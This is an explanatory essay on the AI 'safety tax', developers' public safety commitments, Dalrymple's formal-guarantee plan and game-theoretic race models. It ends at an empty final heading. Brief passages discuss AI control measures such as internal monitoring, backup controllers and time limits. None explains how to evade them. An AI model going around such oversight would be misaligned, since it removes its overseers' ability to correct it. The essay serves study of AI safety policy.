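# Who would pay a large safety tax on AI development, and what public safety commitments cost the developers who make them

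## What is a safety tax, and what is a unilateral safety commitment?

A safety tax is the extra delay, expense, computing power ("compute") or loss of capability that comes with building a safe AI system rather than an unsafe one of the same kind. It falls on the companies that train the most capable AI models, called developers from here on. The word "tax" is a metaphor, since no government collects it. Many writers call it the alignment tax, because alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Some developers have publicly promised to accept such burdens, and these promises are called safety commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed policy containing them in 2023. A developer can lose trust if it later changes its commitments.

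LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, describes two extremes between which the tax can in principle lie. At one extreme there is no tax. A developer loses nothing by making its system safe, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, the tax is so high that the developer must choose between an unsafe system and no system at all. *What is an alignment tax*, a similar explainer, describes the safe system in this case as one that would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be completely useless. LessWrong's contributors expect the tax to fall somewhere in between.

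### The forms of the cost

Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into lower performance, development expense and time before release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra compute a safe system needs to catch up. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unsafe system, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the average bill rises by 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that counts the first attempt, which the unsafe system needs too.)

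Refusing some uses also counts as lost performance. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that blocked some legitimate requests, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike called the link between fewer restrictions and more users a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

Staff time and delay are easier to see in a company's records. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. OpenAI took about nine months to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but by 2022 it could do the same in three because it could reuse data and code. Those figures are old, and Leike warned against assuming that the time will keep falling, because developers will need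 new methods once models do work that people struggle to check, and those methods will take time to develop. A demand for mathematical proof of safety would presumably add most to staff time and delay.

A developer can choose, to some extent, whether a safety tax reduces its service to customers or delays its models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among paying customers, research on stronger models and safety research, with starting shares of 45, 50 and 5%. More compute for safety must come from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, each new model still arrives on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from research on stronger models, every later model arrives late. Progress slows by a smaller proportion than the cut in compute, because Gan assumes that halving research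 compute slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. Which source hurts customers less depends on how much they stand to gain when the research is finished, because they lose more from each month of delay if that gain is larger.

The size of the tax may also change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats it as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability. Engineers solved the problem of noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which have cost little to apply since. Computer security needs continued spending because each new system opens new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to mix these two patterns, with the ratio peaking midway, when the technology is already powerful but the safety research is unfinished. Paying should be fairly easy if the ratio never exceeds 0.1%, but would require very serious coordination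 if safety spending must at some point reach a thousand times capability spending. A developer that could afford the average tax might still be unwilling to pay the peak, particularly if it came suddenly.

### What a rival adds to the bill

The cost of delay is hard to estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer could release an unsafe system today that would be worth 100 to it. Making the system safe takes three months of testing and more compute, and the safe version refuses some requests that customers would have paid for. The safe version is worth 80, after allowing for the sales the developer misses during testing, so the tax is 20 if there is no competitor in the market.

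The tax also depends on what rivals do. If a rival releases a similar system at once, some customers will not wait. If a quarter of them leave during the three months and never come back, the safe system is worth 60 and the tax doubles to 40, although the developer did the same safety work. If half leave, the system is worth 40 and the tax is 60. If the rival spends the same three months on testing, customers have no similar system to switch to and the tax stays at 20. The rival's early release could also lower the tax. If its hurried system fails in public and customers worth 10 switch to the safe system, that system is worth 90 and the tax is 10.

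So the developer can estimate the first 20 from its own accounts, but the rest depends on someone else's decision. Leike noted that even a developer without competitors loses income on each day of delay if customers would have paid for the unsafe model. In a competitive market, he thought, a performance tax of as little as 10% might be prohibitive, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. A common rule, which limits every competing developer at once, would remove the loss to rivals but leave the first 20 in place.

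### Paying the tax or reducing it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax: paying it and reducing it. The EA Forum's entry on the subject divides paying into persuading individual companies or governments to bear the cost and helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. To reduce the tax, researchers can work on kinds of AI that are easier to align, or find ways to align the kinds developers already prefer, until developers would accept the remaining cost anyway. The two responses work together, since a smaller tax requires less willingness to pay.

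For lost capability, how far the tax can fall is partly a mathematical question. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, points out that researchers use the term loosely, and proposes a formal definition. A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction in this space, *v*, of length 1, and that the model's capabilities correspond to other directions, which together span a subspace *C*. Safety training may shift the model's representations by at most a distance *B*. The tax rate is

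τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where P_C v is the shadow that the safety direction casts on the capability subspace. The rate runs from 0 to 1. At 0, safety lies at right angles to every capability, and training can use the whole distance *B* without disturbing any of them. In general the largest safety gain that leaves capabilities untouched is B√(1 − τ). A rate of 0.36 therefore still leaves 80% of the full gain free of charge, while a rate of 1 leaves none.

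Young then splits the rate into two parts. One part remains at any scale because safety and some capability depend on the same features of the data. The other arises because a model must fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow, provided that the number of capabilities does not grow in step. Several earlier experiments are consistent with this account, but Young does not claim them as evidence because they would also fit other theories. The definition also leaves out delay and wages.

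τ equals 1 in two opposite cases, when safety and capability pull against each other completely and when they point the same way, because it squares the overlap. In the second case, training for one improves the other. Safety work that also improves capability is called an alignment windfall, or a negative alignment tax. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Leike reported that human judges on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters and without this training. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on such results. It notes that all the leading developers adopted RLHF, probably because it improved their products and not out of concern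 about catastrophe. It also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training made small models somewhat less capable but improved large ones.

Readers of the essay raised three objections that seem hard to dismiss. The first was that raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. A model trained only for helpfulness would probably be more useful still, so harmlessness still carries a tax. The second was opportunity cost. If the money spent on safety would have bought more capability elsewhere, the spending is a tax even when it improves the product. The third was that today's safety work could make models more useful even if building a safe system of transformative power remains far harder than building a dangerous one. This last objection was largely accepted in reply. RLHF is good evidence that safety work can bring windfalls, but much weaker evidence that those windfalls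 will cover the safety tax on systems whose work people cannot easily check.

### Who sets the amount

Where a tax remains, somebody has to decide how much of it to accept. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, separates two situations. In one, the developer takes the risk seriously and uses its own judgement, but can give up only so much for safety, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it fears what would happen if that competitor caught up. It therefore chooses the measures that remove the most risk for what it gives up. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk and acts because regulators, staff or the public press it to. Political feasibility then decides which measures it adopts, and this depends on whether outsiders understand a measure, whether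 they can verify it, and which groups happen to like it.

The size of the safety tax a developer pays is a poor guide to how safe its systems are, because pressure can lead developers to choose measures that are easy to verify over measures that remove more risk. Suppose one measure costs 5 and removes half the risk, but consists of internal monitoring that outsiders cannot inspect. Another costs 15 and removes a tenth of the risk, but a regulator can check it in an afternoon. A developer using its own judgement would choose the first. A developer under pressure may well choose the second, which costs three times as much and removes a fifth as much risk. Pressure does not always distort the choice in this way. Redwood Research's post gives the example of employees who bargain with their own company, for instance by threatening to quit. They know enough to ask for the measures that do the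 most good for the cost, and they can see whether the company delivers.

### Unilateral and conditional commitments

A developer can also announce in advance what safety tax it will accept. A unilateral commitment is a public promise of restraint that holds whatever rivals do. A conditional commitment holds only if rivals or governments do something the developer specified beforehand. In the example above, a developer that unilaterally promises to test for three months accepts the loss of 20 plus whatever it loses to rivals. A developer that promises to test only if its rivals do the same limits its loss to 20, but its promise gives no protection if a rival rushes ahead.

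Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary, published policy on catastrophic risk that links the capabilities of the company's models to the safeguards they require. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains both unilateral and conditional promises. Anthropic lists plans that it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does". For example, it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including security controls and automatic filters on dangerous requests, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The conditional promises are in an appendix. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have,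 a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary.

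The weak point of these conditional promises is that Anthropic, as it concedes, will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its judgement, so the company that would lose from a delay also decides whether its promise requires one. Williams and Freund observe that the earlier policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas the 2026 policy begins with weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. A developer unsure of what its rivals are doing would therefore keep strong safeguards under the earlier policy but weak ones under the 2026 policy.

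A commitment can affect a developer's reputation when the developer announces it, keeps it, weakens it or withdraws it. Any reputational damage is a loss of trust or goodwill among customers, staff, investors, officials or the public, and these groups may react differently. If a developer drops a promise that cost it sales, an investor may be relieved, while an engineer who joined because of the promise may leave.

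A developer can gain credit on the day it announces a commitment, but it gives nothing up until it has to keep the promise, so sceptics can reasonably wait to see whether it does. Credit for keeping the promise depends on what outsiders can see, and a model that a company quietly holds back for three months looks much like one that was not ready. Similarly, a secret breach doesn't reduce trust in the developer until somebody discovers it.

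A developer weakens a commitment when it keeps the commitment but raises the threshold, delays the date or adds an exception. How much trust it loses depends on what people thought it had promised, which may differ from the wording. Anthropic's earlier policy included an exception in case rivals did not adopt similar safeguards, yet many readers took its pledge to pause as binding. Williams and Freund report that some of them lost trust in the company's commitments when it dropped the pledge in 2026. Withdrawing a commitment removes it altogether. Williams and Freund nevertheless preferred an open withdrawal, with reasons, to a promise that Anthropic would not have followed in practice.

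## How much would formal safety guarantees cost?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof or numerical bound showing that a system will not cause specified harms, relative to a stated model of the world. The best-known plan for producing one is David "davidad" Dalrymple's, which he first called the open agency architecture and later led a programme to develop at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, broadened the plan. The paper argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as operators of critical infrastructure already must. It also claims that guaranteed systems could stay competitive with systems without guarantees, which would make the safety tax small, though most critics expect it to be very large.

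Developers now rely mainly on tests. They put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or they ask skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, his thesis for the ARIA programme, objects that a test can reveal a problem but that a clean result gives little confidence, because users will try prompts that nobody tested and will build models into larger programs. A guarantee would instead cover every situation in a defined set *I*, which may be infinite:

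for every *C* in *I*, P(harm | *C*) ≤ *p*

Here *C* is a starting condition of the environment in which the system will work, and *p* is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

### What each step costs

One application Dalrymple suggests is an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. To guarantee its safety formally, somebody has to write a world model, which describes mathematically how generators, power lines and consumers behave, and a specification, which defines the harm and sets a limit on its probability. One of Dalrymple's examples allows a chance of less than one in 10,000 that the system harms a person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A verifier then has to check a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

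The open agency architecture would extend this method from a grid to most of what a powerful AI system might affect. Kolly and Segerie describe the work in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. AI models close to human level would go through about two million scientific papers and turn the findings into a formal world model, which human experts would check line by line. The world model would have to combine theories at different scales, so that the simulation could apply the laws of chemistry when a robot runs a chemistry experiment without having to compute them the rest of the time. Where theories compete, the world model would keep several, and the proof would have to hold even for the worst case among them. Researchers would probably need to invent a new programming language for this.

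Building the world model would therefore mainly take time, including the time of people who are hard to find. The plan handles competing theories with infra-Bayesianism, a branch of mathematics. Kolly and Segerie repeat a claim that only three people in the world fully understood it.

The main drawback of the specification is that it makes an AI system less useful. Dalrymple does not try to write down everything that people value. *Safety First*, a LessWrong post on this part of the plan, explains that safety only requires ruling out actively harmful outcomes, which is hopefully easier than making an AI system do good. For example, Dalrymple says you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. But crude rules also forbid some good things. He would define most harms as crossing a boundary, such as the one around a person's body. He expects that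 a system under this rule could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A developer might therefore have to give up some of the most valuable uses of AI in medicine.

Writing the specification also takes time, because governments, companies and other groups would have to negotiate which risks are acceptable. Someone would first have to decide who takes part and how much weight each group gets.

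Training and proof both need compute. The system learns by trial and error inside the simulated world, and an AI model then searches for a proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification. The search may be very hard, but a small, simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI model that found it. Kolly and Segerie report that the largest networks researchers could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. For systems that learn by trial and error, however, researchers could still verify behaviour only in simple environments.

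A developer that finds no proof cannot use the system, even if it is harmless. Dalrymple discusses one way to soften this restriction: a verifier checks each action just before the system takes it. The verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still restore safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. On the grid, each false alarm would hand control to a program designed only to keep the grid stable, so customers would lose any savings the more capable system was providing.

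An approved system would also work under time limits. In Kolly and Segerie's example, the system that makes high-level plans has a week, and the narrower systems that carry them out have a minute. Each must then stop so that people can start again if they dislike the result.

### From a particle accelerator to a "95% safety tax"

Dalrymple agreed with Kolly and Segerie that the world model would be one of the most significant science projects in history, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The collider cost several billion dollars, which a group of large developers or governments could afford.

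Kolly and Segerie worried more about the delay. They listed a "high alignment tax" first among their criticisms, because the major developers would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of compute. Agreement would be harder to reach because the plan needs AI models almost as capable as people to write the world model, so the halt would come just when every developer was close to the most valuable systems. Kolly and Segerie thought that models capable of this work could already write publishable machine-learning papers, and they regarded that ability as the point at which AI could begin to improve itself.

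A much larger figure comes from a reader of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a LessWrong post about the ARIA programme, who doubted that a "95% safety tax" would appeal to anyone. The reader was referring to a passage in Dalrymple's thesis, which argued that rivals could rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees if this made it safe to release AI's full potential within 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The 5% is therefore the least that rivals would need to receive during that period, not a forecast of what guaranteed systems would earn or a claim that humanity would permanently lose 95% of AI's value.

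An appendix to the thesis contains the calculation. Let α₀ be the share of value that guaranteed systems deliver during the first *T* years, and let γ be the discount factor, which says how much a benefit is worth if it arrives a year later. The share of value kept over all time is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The last term covers the period after year *T*, when the restrictions end. Dalrymple uses an interest rate of 5.33%, which makes γ about 0.95. He represents a successful programme with a *T* of ten years and an α₀ of 16.9%, which makes γᵀ about 0.59 and α about 0.66. The tax in this example is 83% over the ten years alone, and including the later benefits lowers it to 34%.

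Dalrymple then imagines two players who each choose between guaranteed and unconstrained AI. He assumes that unconstrained AI has a 50% chance of ending in a catastrophic accident and guaranteed AI a 0.6% chance. A player who chooses guarantees while the other does not has a 5% chance of winning the race. Winning with unconstrained AI that works is worth 1, losing to it is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to both. Each player can then expect the following:

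| | Rival chooses guaranteed AI | Rival chooses unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses unconstrained AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better to match its rival, accepting the tax if the rival accepts it and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Both players prefer the outcome in which they both accept the tax, but each will accept it only if confident that the other will.

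The 5% makes little difference. With Dalrymple's numbers, a player whose rival cooperates would accept a wait of about 13 years even if guaranteed systems earned nothing in the meantime, and earning 5% would extend this only to about 14. The players cooperate because they put the chance of disaster at one in two. If they put it at 10%, racing against a cooperative rival would be worth 0.89 to them and cooperating would still be worth 0.66, so both would race. In the ten-year example, cooperation stops being rational once the players put the chance of an accident below about a third, as many executives and officials presumably do.

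The 0.6% also assumes that the guarantees work. Writing as davidad in a forum reply (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*), Dalrymple described the open agency architecture as a research agenda and put its chance of working in time at only about 30%. A developer asked to stop for a year or more would want to know what happens if it doesn't work in time.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

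A proof applies only to the world model, so a danger that the model leaves out can still cause harm. This is the main technical criticism of the plan. It also affects the cost, because the comparison with the collider becomes less plausible as the model has to include more.

One reader of Kolly and Segerie's post gave the deliberately modest example of guaranteeing that your screen correctly shows which program is running on your computer. An AI system might exploit an undiscovered software flaw to falsify the display. Ruling this out seems to require verifying all the computer's software and hardware, and if verified computers cost far more than ordinary ones, the estimate fails. A later reviewer of the post found this objection convincing and also doubted that anyone could build and run a robot factory with proofs of safety, which the reviewer considered roughly the minimum that useful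 AI should be able to do.

Chemistry poses a similar problem. Kolly and Segerie argued that the model would need to cover only quantum chemistry and larger scales, not advanced physics, because a system that passed verification would be too cautious to attempt risky physics experiments. A reader with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation replied that this would still leave most of the difficulty. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores.

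Defenders of the plan reply that the model can be rough as long as it overestimates danger rather than underestimating it. If the model cannot rule out that an action exploits a software flaw, the verifier rejects the action and training penalises it. The system then learns to prefer simple actions whose safety is easy to prove, so nobody has to list every flaw or simulate every molecule. Dalrymple would also monitor the system in use and compare incoming data with the model's predictions, so that people notice when they no longer match.

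This is a good answer to the claim that proofs about the physical world are impossible, but requiring such proofs would still limit what an AI system can do. The rougher the model, the more harmless actions the verifier has to reject, and a system whose every action is rejected is safe but useless. The size of the safety tax depends largely on how much useful work the system could still do, which is not yet known. The approach also offers little protection against dangers that nobody has imagined, since none of the competing theories include them. Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism does not solve this problem.

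### Would anyone agree to pay?

The reviewer who brought up the robot factory had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person. The reviewer also doubted that the safety tax was politically feasible, even if every technical part of the plan worked. The reader who coined the phrase "95% safety tax" had a similar worry and suggested that the plan would need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints.

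Another reader answered that Dalrymple has a safety plan and also a governance plan to bring about this change. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* likewise argues that developers now have reason to race partly because no slower path offers strong grounds for confidence in safety. A research programme that showed such a path to be practical would give them something to agree on.

Dalrymple set out the political side in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation. Each country or company in the coalition would state its own goals and its own view of how the world works. Software would then look for a plan that gives all of them an acceptable share of the benefits. Dalrymple thought decision-makers would find it easier to join a coalition if they knew in advance how it would govern the result. He also thought rules presented as a matter of fairness and public benefit would win more support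 than rules about technical safety alone. Many companies with different strengths could divide the work among themselves, as countries did with the International Space Station. Under his timetable, developers would agree to invest in the plan by 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be at work by 2029.

The governance plan partly answers the objection by explaining why a developer might prefer a shared project to a race, and the payoff table shows that this preference need not be altruistic. But Dalrymple says his argument works only if decision-makers believe that the race carries a real chance of catastrophe even for the winner. He was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread. With the numbers in his own model, a small chance is not nearly enough. Each side must also trust the other to keep to the agreement, because a player who accepts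 the safety tax alone gets a payoff of 0.08. Enforcement remains a worry because sharing the benefits gives rivals a reason to sign but no way to check whether others are secretly training unconstrained systems.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA has since moved away from this political goal. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, writes in the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on the plan has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

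Ammann also attributes the change to AI advancing faster than the programme's founders expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt advanced AI models to write world models and find proofs. It cancelled that branch of the programme and moved the money to tools that let AI agents produce verified software and other verified designs in large quantities. The cancelled branch would also have trained a controller for a complex system, in simulation, and tested whether it could carry a guarantee and still outperform ordinary controllers. This was the programme's most direct test of the claim that guaranteed AI can compete. The revised programme may still fund such controllers, but its first priority is cybersecurity.

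By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools and theory but still had some left for applications. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann cites an older project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that formal verification works on real systems. Its researchers built verified software components, some of which ran on a helicopter that can carry a crew, and these withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Verifying even such components has taken a great deal of human labour, which has grown steeply with the size of the system.

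Demonstrations of the original plan have come slowly. In a review of the post, either Kolly or Segerie praised Dalrymple for building a coalition and securing about $74 million over four years, but was mainly concerned about the lack of prototypes. The first stage of the plan, due in 2023, included a small demonstration based on the video game Super Mario, but two years later nobody had published one. ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes in video games.

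Rapid progress in AI leaves less time before developers build systems that may need guarantees, which makes a delay of several years harder to accept. It also makes proofs cheaper, because AI agents can do the laborious work of finding them. The savings should come first in software, where a program's code already describes precisely what it does. No comparable description exists for a factory or a hospital, so falling costs in cybersecurity are weak evidence of what guarantees would cost for AI that acts in the physical world.

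### Cheaper assurance and the cost of security

A safety case is a cheaper alternative. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. A developer writing one for the grid controller could combine test results, limits on what the controller may do, and a plan for switching it off. The developer would not need a formal model of the whole grid, and could write the case for a system it had already built. A safety case provides less certainty than a formal guarantee, because the argument may rest on the same tests that Dalrymple considers inadequate, and a reviewer has to judge whether they are good enough.

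A developer could combine the two approaches by proving that the program enforcing the controller's limits contains no errors and relying on tests for everything else. Ammann envisages regulators accepting verified components as part of a company's safety case if they can confirm that the proof applies to the system in use. The review of Kolly and Segerie's post suggests another compromise, constructability, in which developers would give up formal proofs but still build AI systems with ordinary software engineering methods.

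How much a safety case delays a developer depends on when it is due and how strict the reviewer is. If it is due only before release, the developer can write it during training, so it may cause little delay. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before developers could continue frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which train their most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour. Under this proposal, a weak case would delay the training itself and every later model that depends on it. Even so, a developer that can make its case in weeks would lose far less time than one that has to wait for a formal world model. A lenient reviewer could reduce the delay to almost nothing, but the case would then provide little safety.

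Neither a proof nor a safety case protects anyone if a thief copies the model and runs it without its safeguards. Dalrymple saw a related danger in his own research, because methods for making AI meet any specification would also help people who write harmful ones. He therefore wanted the machine-learning part of the programme done in a secure environment, with strict measures against leaks.

Protecting a model from the most capable state attackers could require a long delay. RAND, a US research organisation, places this protection at the highest of its security levels for AI and has said it is not currently possible. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says that reaching it could require a pause of years. If he is right, security alone could delay a developer for longer than the one-year halt that Kolly and Segerie gave as a minimum for the open agency architecture.

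## Why does competition make developers unwilling to pay?

A developer may refuse a delay, whether of a few weeks or several years, because a rival could use the time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an influential model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system first. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, safety work slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. Whenever one team cuts its safety work, the others gain a reason to cut theirs.

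Competition can push developers to accept risks that leave them all worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two equally skilled teams compete for a prize worth 100, and only the winner's system can cause an accident, which would destroy the prize. If both teams take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If one team saves time by accepting a 10% risk of an accident, it is sure to win and can expect 90. Its rival, which would otherwise get nothing, can then accept a 20% risk, win instead and expect 80. If the teams move in steps of ten points, each gains by accepting one step more risk than the other until both accept an 80% risk. Each can then expect only 10, compared with 50 if both had stayed careful, but a team that returns to full safety alone loses and gets nothing.

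The outcome is this extreme because the teams are equally skilled and the smallest advantage decides who wins. A team far ahead of its rivals could take most precautions and still finish first. Close races therefore look more dangerous than lopsided ones, which is a problem for governments that want a competitive AI industry.

### Helping a rival catch up

Whether closing the gap between rivals makes them less safe depends on the size of the safety tax, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. The tax appears as a number, θ. For a given amount of compute spent on safety, the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

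p^(−θ)

where p is the system's performance. Take a system with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If its developer doubles performance and spends nothing more on safety, the chance falls to 82% when θ is 1 and to 69% when θ is 2. When θ is 0, extra performance costs no safety. It can even be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

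Jensen and his co-authors modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halved the price of compute for one or both. When the tax was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one was better for safety than helping the stronger one, because both were willing to invest in safety but a developer that fell too far behind would have started skimping on it. When the tax was high, it was better to help the leader, because helping the weaker developer put pressure on a leader that could otherwise have been somewhat cautious. At the highest values of θ, it was best to help neither.

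A large enough subsidy to a single developer could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could spend heavily on safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size, so the winner gains nothing by making its system more capable than winning requires. Smaller subsidies were less reliable, even when they went to the more safety-conscious developer, because its rival might cut corners to keep up.

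Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of inputs but did not prove that the results hold in general. The results are still a reason to doubt that more competition and more safety always go together. If formal guarantees are as expensive as most critics expect, subsidised compute for smaller developers could make every developer less willing to pay for them.

### The price of one month's delay

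Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept the delay. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers commits a fixed share of its compute to research on stronger models. A developer that commits a smaller share finishes later, which gives safety research more time to accumulate results. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the value of all of them.

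Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, the sum of the risk over every month of development. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%. *V* is how much *H* falls when every developer delays one more month, so a *V* of 1% means *H* falls by 0.01.

Under a common rule, all the developers finish a month later. They gain the full *V*. They lose *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is the fraction of value that disappears when a benefit arrives a month late. Nobody loses ground to anybody else, so the rule that serves the developers best accepts the month if

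V ≥ r

A developer that delays alone gets a worse bargain. It makes only its own work safer, so it removes V/N of the hazard, but it still loses the whole of *r*. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which is the value of leading the market. To calculate this loss, Gan uses two more quantities:

- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
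- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The rest is divided equally among the developers, whoever wins.

In a level race each developer has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by the value of the prize and dividing by what the developer could expect to earn in total gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer therefore accepts the month if

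V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by *N*,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's baseline has three developers, an *r* of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With these values, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. Delaying for a month lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it 2.5% of its expected earnings. Discounting adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. Since the developer receives only a third of the safety benefit, the delay must remove three times as much hazard, or about 8.3%, to be worthwhile. The common rule requires 0.25%, about one thirty-third as much.

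For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month's delay is worth accepting under a common rule if it would lower that chance to 74.9%. A developer in a race would refuse to delay unless a month's delay by everyone would lower it to about 73%.

The difference in speed is large, as Gan's results for several cases show:

| | Compute spent on research into stronger models | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
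|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts research on stronger models, and development finishes only because Gan assumes that the available compute doubles every six months. The rule maximises the developers' combined earnings and ignores harm to anyone else, so three purely selfish companies would choose the 69 months if they could bind one another to it. In this model they refuse the safety tax because each fears paying it while the others don't.

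Developers refuse to accept a large safety tax for two reasons, which reinforce each other. Each developer is competing for a prize that depends on speed, and each bears only a third of the danger it creates. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize did not depend on speed, and to 33% if developers still competed but each counted all the danger from its own work. Both reasons would disappear if developers published every research finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead, but real publications come late and leave things out. Audits remove neither reason if each developer can still choose its speed, and a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

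### How far to trust the numbers

Gan offers these figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes three racing developers spend half their compute on research into stronger models, as he had assumed they would. The 8.3% is therefore the hurdle that would explain the assumed speed, and is not evidence that real developers apply one.

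The result weakens if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25% and refits the model, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 1.7% of the hazard. That threshold is about seven times the common rule's, rather than 33 times. The common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize accounts for about 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule on average, down from 65%. The rest comes from each developer ignoring most of the danger it creates.

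Below a probability of about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume development as fast as in his scenario, so they should be lower than the probability required in his model, but the baseline is still far from ordinary expert opinion.

The model also assumes that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slower development would only keep dangerous systems in use for longer, and even a rule covering all developers would not require them to slow down. Anyone who asks developers for a long delay therefore has to explain what safety researchers would do with the time. The research could still fail and leave the hazard unchanged.

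### When restraint is in a developer's own interest

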